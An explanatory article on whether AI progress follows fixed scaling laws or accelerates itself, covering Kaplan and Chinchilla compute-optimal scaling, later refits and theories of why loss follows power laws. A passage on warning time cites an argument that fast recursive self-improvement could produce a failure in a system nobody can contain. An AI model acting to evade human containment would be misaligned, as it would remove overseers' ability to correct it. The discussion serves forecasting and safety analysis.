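# Does AI progress follow fixed scaling laws or accelerate itself?

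## The question and the quantities it involves

In machine learning, a scaling law is an empirical formula that relates the resources used to train a model to how well the model performs. The best-known ones describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and predict roughly how a much larger one will perform. The formula may give the performance of a model trained with a hundred times more computation, but not the year when anyone will be able to build it.

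That omission has become important because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. If better models help researchers build still better ones, progress might speed itself up, as the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965. This idea is now usually called recursive self-improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain that people use the term inconsistently, sometimes for any technology that contributes to its own improvement and sometimes only for one that improves itself without human help. They replace it with a condition that is stated in terms of a handful of quantities and that researchers can, in principle, measure.

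### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text, where tokens are words or fragments of words. The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts in steps so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

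Loss is the model's average error in this task, and lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over all tokens in a test text and measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token (e⁻³), and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%. The loss cannot reach zero, because nobody could predict every next word of a text written by someone else. The part that no amount of training removes is the irreducible loss, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies with the inherent unpredictability of natural text. The rest is the reducible loss.

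Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training or running a model. For training there is a convenient rule of thumb, which Kaplan and colleagues derive by counting operations. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

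C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, had only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The smaller model took nearly twice the compute.

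Better methods can reach the same level of capability with less training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level, so a method that needs a third as much is three times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If developers use five times more compute each year and their methods become three times more efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Multiplying the two assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on small and large models, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements save more at large scale.

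The last of these terms, elasticity, comes from economics and means the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. In a power law, the output varies as a fixed power of the input, and the elasticity is the exponent. It is also the slope of the line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. If loss varies as compute to the power −0.05, then 1% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.05%, and doubling compute lowers it by 3.4%.

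### How growth looks on a logarithmic chart

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80. In faster-than-exponential growth, the factor rises, as in 10, 20, 80, 640, where the number doubles, then quadruples, then grows eightfold.

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. With time evenly spaced on the horizontal axis, linear growth appears as a curve that flattens, exponential growth as a straight line, and faster-than-exponential growth as a curve that bends upward.

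Exponential growth need not be fast. In 2018, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gave the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but slowly. Computing power growing at the 60% a year of Moore's Law is also exponential. On a logarithmic scale, both are straight lines with different slopes.

A single increase in the rate of exponential growth can be confused with continuing acceleration. The time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. For more recent models, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time at about three and a half months. On that estimate, progress became twice as fast, which in everyday speech is acceleration. But growth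 at either pace is exponential and forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The line bends only where the pace changes, and a chart that covers just the few months around that bend cannot show whether more bending will follow.

The scale of measurement matters as much as the axis. Princeton CITP also pointed to computer chess, where ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially, and concluded that exponential inputs may yield only linear gains. But the chess rating is itself a kind of logarithm. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. No fact about chess determines whether ratings or odds are the real measure of skill, and every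 index of AI capability has the same problem.

### A law in inputs and a trend in time

The observed pace of AI progress is the product of how much capability improves as inputs increase and how fast those inputs grow. A scaling law describes the first, at least for loss. The second depends on how much money investors provide, how many chips factories make, how many researchers there are and how much AI helps them.

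Kaplan and colleagues found that loss scales with compute, when the compute is spent in the best way, with an exponent of roughly −0.05. If compute grows 5x a year, the loss after a year is multiplied by 5 to the power −0.05, or 0.923, which is a fall of 7.7%. If compute grows 25x a year, the factor is 0.851 and the loss falls by about 15%. The law is the same in both cases, and only the amount of compute bought differs. The table follows three paths for three years, starting from a loss of 100.

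| Growth of compute | Compute after three years | Loss after year 1 | Loss after year 2 | Loss after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x every year | 125x | 92.3 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| 25x every year | 15,625x | 85.1 | 72.5 | 61.7 |
| 5x, then 25x, then 125x | 15,625x | 92.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 |

On the bottom path, the loss falls by 7.7% in the first year, 15% in the second and 21% in the third, so progress accelerates even though the scaling law stays fixed. All of the loss in this example is reducible. If part of it were irreducible, the percentage falls would shrink as the loss approached that minimum.

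People mix up the two questions in both directions. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a forum post written soon after the Chinchilla results, is a careful example of one mistake. It borrows a model from nuclear fission, in which the outcome depends on k, the number of units of intelligence a system can add to itself for each unit it gains. Growth explodes if k is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. The post argues that k is probably below 1 because all known scaling laws have strongly diminishing returns. But a scaling law covers only one step of the loop, from compute to loss. The other step is how much extra compute or better method a slightly better model brings in, and no scaling law includes that figure. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so a large elasticity at one step can offset a small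 one at another. The post names this missing step as its main uncertainty, which makes its conclusion much weaker than it sounds.

Treating a steady trend as a scaling law is the opposite mistake, because the trend also depends on how fast compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010, and much of the smooth improvement in AI is due to that growth. If the money ran out, the trend would break, but the scaling law would still hold.

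### Four cases

Behind a chart of AI progress there can be any of four situations.

In the simplest case, inputs grow steadily. Compute grows by a constant factor, say 5x a year, and algorithmic efficiency by another, say 3x. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, the loss in the example falls by 12.7% every year, and the line on the logarithmic chart is straight. In most industries, research has needed more and more people and money to maintain even a steady rate of improvement, and AI assistance may only offset the rising difficulty.

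Inputs can also speed up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Investors may commit more money, or researchers may find a new way to use compute. The arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, looks like an example. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, found that the data on three measures of capability fitted best with a one-off jump for these models and a trend two to three times faster than before. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch AI lists several changes that came within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at tasks) and more compute used for each answer. Human researchers could have made all of these changes without help from AI.

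Feedback that is real but limited produces a one-off speed-up. Suppose AI assistance doubles the pace at which methods improve but adds no further acceleration. Algorithmic efficiency then grows 9x a year instead of 3x, effective compute grows 45x a year, and the yearly fall in loss goes from 12.7% to 17.3%. The line gets steeper and stays straight, or flattens again as improvements become harder to find. Feedback can be weaker still. Princeton CITP worked out the case where a machine's rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Each gain still helps produce the next, but growth is barely faster than linear.

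In self-sustaining acceleration, the rate of progress keeps rising while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. For example, with the same staff and chips, algorithmic efficiency might grow 3x in one year, 4x in the next and 6x in the year after that. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. They note that self-sustaining acceleration may not last, because it depends on elasticities that can fall.

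Money from AI products also pays for more chips, creating a feedback loop through the economy rather than through research. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop as separate and slower. Their basic condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds compute fixed, so a boom in chip purchases does not count, even if AI revenue finances it.

If the number of researchers and chips were frozen tomorrow, progress would slow in the first three cases and keep speeding up only in the last. Nobody is going to run that experiment, so the evidence has to be indirect, and the charts alone are a poor guide. The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (November 2026), is by itself compatible with every case except steady inputs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports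 a common view that the time horizon should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks of work already has most of what it needs for several months. If that is right, the curve would bend upward even without feedback.

### Forecasts and warning time

The cases lead to very different forecasts. Under the exponent of −0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. That increase would take 8.6 years at 5x a year, 4.3 years at 25x a year, and a little over three and a half years on the accelerating path in the table. A collapse in AI investment would end a boom that depends on outside money, but a self-sustaining acceleration could continue on the chips already installed.

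The same differences determine how much warning a society gets. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that, in some economic models, automated research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Laws, safety tests and labour markets would have to adjust in those same months. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* argues that if self-improvement is slow, researchers can find failures in one generation of systems and correct them in the next, but if it is fast enough, the first serious failure may come in a system that nobody can contain any longer.

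AI progress could accelerate substantially while people are still doing part of the research, so full automation would be a late sign of acceleration. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument in a risk report published in February overlooked this possibility.

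## How loss falls with model size, data and compute

The exponent of −0.05 in the examples above comes from experiments that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published in January 2020. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, in subsets ranging from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. On logarithmic axes, the loss on text kept out of training fell along a nearly straight line against each of model size, data and compute, provided that nothing else was in short supply.

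| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Range of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | −0.076 | 5% | 16% | six orders of magnitude |
| Training tokens (D) | −0.095 | 6% | 20% | over two orders of magnitude |
| Compute (C), spent in the best way | −0.050 | 3.4% | 11% | eight orders of magnitude |

The exponent for compute is the smallest because compute has to pay for both a larger model and more text.

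Over the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the loss depended on model size, data and compute and hardly at all on the details of the design, which is why people speak of a law. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similarly sized network with 48 narrower ones. On books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in parallel as the models grew.

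### The advice to build larger models

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. The split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. To find it, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss as a function of model size and the number of training steps. Larger models learned more from each token, so the best use of compute was to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. By their formulas, this model would have 2.7 times as many parameters as one trained to within 2% of its final loss, but would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

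"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended putting nearly all of any increase in compute into model size. The best number of parameters rose as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27, so ten times more compute called for a model 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times more text. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data," and developers followed its advice. After GPT-3 came Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, all trained on roughly as much text as GPT-3.

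Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas could not all hold indefinitely. They recommended increasing the amount of text so slowly as compute grows that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. The two predictions cross at around 9 × 10²³ operations and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. The team inferred that the laws must break down at or before that point, and guessed that the crossing might mark the irreducible loss of language, at about 1.7 nats. The field reached that amount of compute within about two years, and researchers abandoned the advice on data.

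### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same question with a larger set of experiments. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and data.

For the simplest estimate, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted, for every amount of compute, which run had the lowest loss at that point. They also chose nine fixed budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the larger ones less text so that the total stayed the same. Plotted against model size, the loss at each budget forms a valley. A model that is too small cannot absorb what the text contains, and one that is too large sees too little text. The bottom of the valley is the best size. Finally, they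 fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The middle term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the last is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Kaplan's power laws have no term like E, so the loss would fall toward zero if they held indefinitely.

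All three estimates contradicted Kaplan's. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against Kaplan's 0.73, so model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. If compute rises a thousandfold, Kaplan's exponents give a model 155 times larger and 6.5 times more text, while an even split gives about 32 times more of each.

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that 40 to 70 billion parameters was the best size for a model trained with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. They then trained Chinchilla, a model at the upper end of that range, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and over four times its training text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Competitive forecasters had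 expected the best model of June 2023, more than a year later, to score 63.4% on MMLU. Chinchilla scored 65.1% on BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, and Gopher scored 54.4%.

This was a strong test, because the budget was almost 200 times larger than the largest of the nine on which the team had measured the valleys. However, two other factors may have helped Chinchilla. It used a newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, which gave better results by itself in small trials. Its larger training text was also more likely to include passages from the test sets, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on tests of plain text prediction. A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of how the budget is split between model size and training text. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the optimal size is 4.7 billion parameters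 under Kaplan's law and 2.9 billion under Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size with the same settings, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Deriving the best split

The formula allows anyone to work out the compute-optimal split with a little calculus. Compute is fixed, and C ≈ 6ND, so choosing N also settles the number of tokens: D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

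L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger model shrinks the middle term but raises the last one, because it leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in place of C/(6N) gives a simple balance:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, then, the loss from limited size and the loss from limited text stay in a fixed ratio, β to α. If the exponents are similar, the two losses are about equal. Solving for N and D gives

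N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponent for model size has β, the data exponent, in its numerator because the balance requires both terms to shrink at the same rate. The term that shrinks more slowly as its input grows therefore needs that input to grow faster. The β can look like a mistake, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points to a similar oddity in Kaplan's results, where the loss falls faster with data than with model size, yet the advice is to enlarge the model.

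Chinchilla's budget was 5.88 × 10²³ operations. For that budget, the fitted formula with the published values (and β to four decimals, 0.2849) gives a best model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or nearly 60 tokens per parameter. But Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20 tokens per parameter, and their other two estimates agreed with that ratio, so something was wrong with the fitted formula.

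Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out what it was. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the published paper, reading the model size and compute from the position of each dot and the loss from its colour. They set aside five outliers with very little training text and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

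The original fit described the recovered runs poorly, and its margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. These problems had two causes. One of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed that the software searching for the best values stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

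With the refitted values, αA/βB is 0.220 and G is 0.1196. Chinchilla's budget divided by six is 9.8 × 10²², so

N = 0.1196 × (9.8 × 10²²)^0.5126 ≈ 73 billion

D = 9.8 × 10²² / 73 billion ≈ 1.34 trillion

That is 18 tokens per parameter, and it almost exactly matches Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built. The formula also shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Its limited size accounted for 0.050 nats of its reducible loss, and its limited text for 0.132. For Chinchilla the two figures are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075.

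The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. At budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio between 4 and 40. Missing the best ratio wastes little compute, because loss changes slowly near it. In the refitted formula, a model twice the ideal size needs about 19% more compute to reach the same loss, and Kaplan and colleagues reported a similar figure. The rule also accounts only for training compute. A small model is cheaper to run, so developers who expect many users often train one on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

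### Why the two studies disagreed

Kaplan and Hoffmann trained similar networks on similar text but found different exponents, 0.73 and 0.50 respectively. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how much the optimizer adjusts the network at each step. Developers usually raise it gradually at the beginning of training, a phase called warmup, and lower it towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so the runs they cut short never reached the low rates at the end. The loss of those runs was higher than it could have been, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. Two studies from 2024 tested this explanation, and both found that it accounted for little of the gap.

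Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which are the entries of a table that converts each token into a list of numbers for the network to process. The table is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up half the total in a model with about ten million other parameters, and more in smaller models. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with one million parameters outside the table has 5.7 million in all, and a model with a billion outside it has 1.05 billion in all. The second model is therefore a thousand times larger than the first by Kaplan's count, but only about 180 times larger in total parameters. Because the count without embeddings must grow more for a given improvement, the balance condition gives it a higher exponent.

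To check this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs over Kaplan's range of sizes, counted parameters and compute as Kaplan had, and fitted the exponent again. They got 0.74 with the original Chinchilla values and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

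Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used far more compute in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. In over 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, they first reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected features of the set-up one after another. The table gives the exponent for model size at each step on one of their two datasets. The exponents on the other dataset were nearly the same.

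| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 |
| Compute of the final layer included | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to the length of each run | 0.571 |
| Batch size, learning rate and an optimizer setting tuned for each model size | 0.497 |

The sequence starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw result was 0.88, which his team lowered to 0.73 by estimating the effect of a better batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments. The final layer converts the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and leaving it out understates the compute of the smallest models by up to 90%. Kaplan's warmup took about 1.6 billion tokens, more than the optimal total amount of training for many small models. Those models had to process extra text to get past the warmup, which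 made them seem to need more data than they did and made the need for data seem to grow slowly as models got larger. Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential to match the learning-rate decay to each run, but this correction moved the exponent by only 0.03. The bottom row of the table uses no decay.

The two studies disagree about how much of the gap comes from the counting alone. Porian's experiments deserve more weight here because they used about a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song's and varied more of the set-up. The studies agree on the kind of error, since every fault they found was large in small models and would fade in large ones. These faults tilted the line at its lower end, and developers then extended it to models over a hundred times larger than any Kaplan had trained.

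*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors in model size distort the fit most when every model is off by the same number of parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that the sizes Hoffmann listed differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the network dimensions printed beside them. Correcting the sizes made no meaningful difference to the fit, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed at about 20. They then distorted the sizes on purpose. Multiplying every size by the same number changed the ratio but not its trend, and random errors mostly widened the uncertainty. Adding a constant number of parameters to every model produced fitted values of α from 0.199 to 0.481 and made the best ratio drift as compute grew. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly an error of this sort, since it removes a large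 share of a small model and almost nothing from a large one.

Schaeffer and colleagues, like Besiroglu and colleagues, reanalysed Hoffmann's runs without training new models, so their result is evidence that the analysis is sound but not an independent measurement. Porian's tuned runs do provide an independent measurement, and their fit puts the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. Besiroglu and colleagues cite two others, from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which both found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion. DeepSeek also found that better text favours somewhat larger models with fewer tokens per parameter.

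### What it costs to halve the reducible loss

The same derivation gives the relation between loss and compute. If N and D follow the compute-optimal split, both reducible terms fall as the same power of compute:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

With the refitted exponents, γ is 0.178. Ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third (10^(−0.178) ≈ 0.66), and halving it takes about 49 times as much (2^(1/0.178)). The table starts from the best model for Chinchilla's budget.

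| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 times more | 240 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times more | 770 billion | 12.7 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times more | 2.5 trillion | 39 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053 nats, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023, although each increase is ten times as large in absolute terms as the one before.

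Under Kaplan's exponent, halving the loss takes a million times more compute, assuming none of the loss is irreducible. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, 1.82 of the total loss of 1.97 is irreducible, so no amount of compute can halve the total. These results do not conflict, because a curve slowly approaching a minimum looks almost like a straight line over the range that Kaplan studied. When Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's formula over that range and fitted a power law with no minimum, they got an exponent of −0.069, not far from the −0.057 in Kaplan's own unadjusted fit. At Chinchilla's scale the curve is much flatter, and 1% more compute lowers the total loss by only about 0.014%.

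The factor of 49 depends on the fit. Hoffmann's original values give an exponent of 0.155 and a factor of 88. Porian and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.1 in their smaller experiments, which would give a factor of about 1,000. The fits differ partly because nobody can observe the irreducible loss directly. A fit that estimates it to be higher leaves less reducible loss, which then appears to fall faster. Porian's runs also kept the learning rate constant, and lowering it towards the end of training seemed to make the loss fall faster as compute grew.

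Strongly diminishing returns do not make the law less reliable. Porian and colleagues tested their curve by training one more model with about three times the largest compute budget in the fit, and its loss of 2.943 nats matched the predicted trend. Longer extrapolations are riskier. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they saw signs that the best model size grows a little more slowly at high budgets than it would under a pure power law. They had no explanation for this and left it out of their formula.

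Under a law of this shape, steady progress requires exponentially growing compute. With the refitted exponents, each halving of the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute of the one before, so a halving takes 2.4 years if compute grows 5x a year.

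## Why loss follows a power law, and what can change the law

Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times more compute only as long as the exponent in the fitted formula stays at 0.178. For compute-optimal training, the formula reduces to

L = E + K/C^γ

where E is the irreducible loss, γ is the exponent and K is a constant that depends on the methods and the training text. Researchers obtained all three numbers by fitting curves to experiments, so a different network, training method or body of text might change them. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss K/C^γ is a straight line against compute. A smaller K shifts the line down, and a larger γ makes it steeper.

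The two changes affect the pace of progress very differently. A method that halves the compute needed at every scale lowers K by about 12%, which gives a developer whose compute grows 5x a year a one-time gain of about five months. Suppose instead that a method raises γ from 0.178 to 0.20 and makes no difference at today's scale. The table shows how much compute each method needs to match the old method.

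| Compute used by the old method | With half the constant cost | With the larger exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.5x | 1x |
| 1,000x | 500x | about 470x |
| 1,000,000x | 500,000x | about 220,000x |

With the larger exponent, each halving of the reducible loss takes 32 times more compute instead of 49. If compute grows 5x a year, that takes 2.2 years instead of 2.4. The line is steeper but still straight. At that constant growth of compute, progress would accelerate only if γ kept rising or K improved at an increasing rate.

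### Dividing up the data

A photograph consists of many thousands of pixel values, but realistic photographs differ in far fewer independent ways. The set of realistic photographs forms a manifold, and the number of independent ways they differ is its dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that a network uses its parameters to divide this manifold into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each.

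With N regions in d dimensions, each region has a width s of about N^(−1/d), so halving the width takes 2^d times as many regions. Many networks approximate a curved function by flat pieces. The error of a flat piece grows as s², and a loss that squares the error grows as s⁴. The reducible part of the next-token loss behaves in the same way, which gives

L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

The more dimensions the data has, the more slowly the loss falls and the longer the power law lasts.

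Sharma and Kaplan tested this theory on networks that learned to imitate other, randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the exponent almost exactly matched the theory's prediction from the measured dimension. The match was much worse for language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in GPT-type models. This doesn't refute the theory, which allows loss to fall faster when the data has some simple structure, but it means the theory doesn't predict the exponent for language.

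In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data, D, since the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). In image classification, they found that merging categories into broader ones did not change the exponent, while switching datasets or adding noise to the images changed it strongly. On this account, the exponent depends mostly on the data, and a better architecture changes it only by finding a description of the data with fewer dimensions.

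### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from a different picture. They assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequencies follow a power law, the k-th quantum is relevant to a fraction of examples

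p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α))

Each missing quantum adds a fixed amount to the loss on the examples that need it. After a model has learned the first n, its reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

L − E ∝ p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ ∫ from n to ∞ of k^(−(1+α)) dk ∝ n^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss falls as N^(−α). For data, if a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, it learns the quanta for which D × p_k exceeds that minimum. n is then proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) had already derived the same exponent for data from a simpler model, and found that many but not all distributions of data produce power laws.

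Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that satisfies these assumptions, with 500 subtasks, each less frequent than the one before. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. In Pythia, a family of public language models, the researchers measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size, leaving out the largest of the seven models because it did not fit the trend. At that exponent, the hundredth quantum would come up about 1/150 as often as the first, and doubling the number of quanta would lower the loss by 5.6%.

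Michaud and colleagues looked for the quanta themselves by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters of the smallest model mattered for predicting them. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, but the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result supports the theory only weakly. On most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes, so for the theory to hold, each of those tokens would have to depend on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

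The predicted relation between the two exponents also fits badly. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size implies 0.071 for data, but he measured 0.095. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the model-size exponent of 0.348 implies 0.258 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem for training steps: the theoretical model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls.

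### Newer theories

Each account depends on a property of real text that is hard to measure, either its dimension or its skill frequencies. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two quantities that can be measured. The first is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−b). The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls with n tokens of context, where the gap between that uncertainty and its minimum shrinks as n^(−g).

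In a text of D tokens, random noise in the measured connections is about D^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn to use context only up to the distance n where n^(−b) equals the noise, which is D^(1/(2b)). Substituting that distance for n in n^(−g) gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−g/(2b)). The predicted exponents are 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both agreed with the training curves of small models, with no adjustable parameters. This test is much stricter than those the earlier theories passed, but the useful context in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while current models can take in more than 100,000.

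Power laws can also appear without any power law in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli et al., 2026) found them in models trained on random walks through networks of connected points. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that they arise because language models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. This interference is inversely proportional to the model's width for a wide range of feature frequencies. If a model stored only the most frequent features and kept them separate, the frequencies would determine the exponent, much as in Michaud's account.

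Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine this argument with two similar ones, about the depth of the network and the function that turns its output into probabilities. They conclude that, for almost any text, the reducible loss should fall as the power −1/3 of both model size and data, and −1/6 of compute. These exponents are close to the refitted Chinchilla values, though halving the reducible loss would require 64 times as much compute instead of 49. They also fit Farseer, a separately designed family of models. Liu and Gore explain the lower exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues by proposing that the statistics of the text matter early in training and the generic mechanisms dominate later. The evidence is less independent of the theory than it looks, because the fits mostly hold the exponents at the theoretical values and adjust only the constants.

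### What better networks change

For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues used about 50 years of processor time to train models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The exponents relating error to dataset size ranged from −0.07 to −0.35 across these tasks. Within each task, better architectures and optimizers lowered the error by a constant factor but did not change the exponent.

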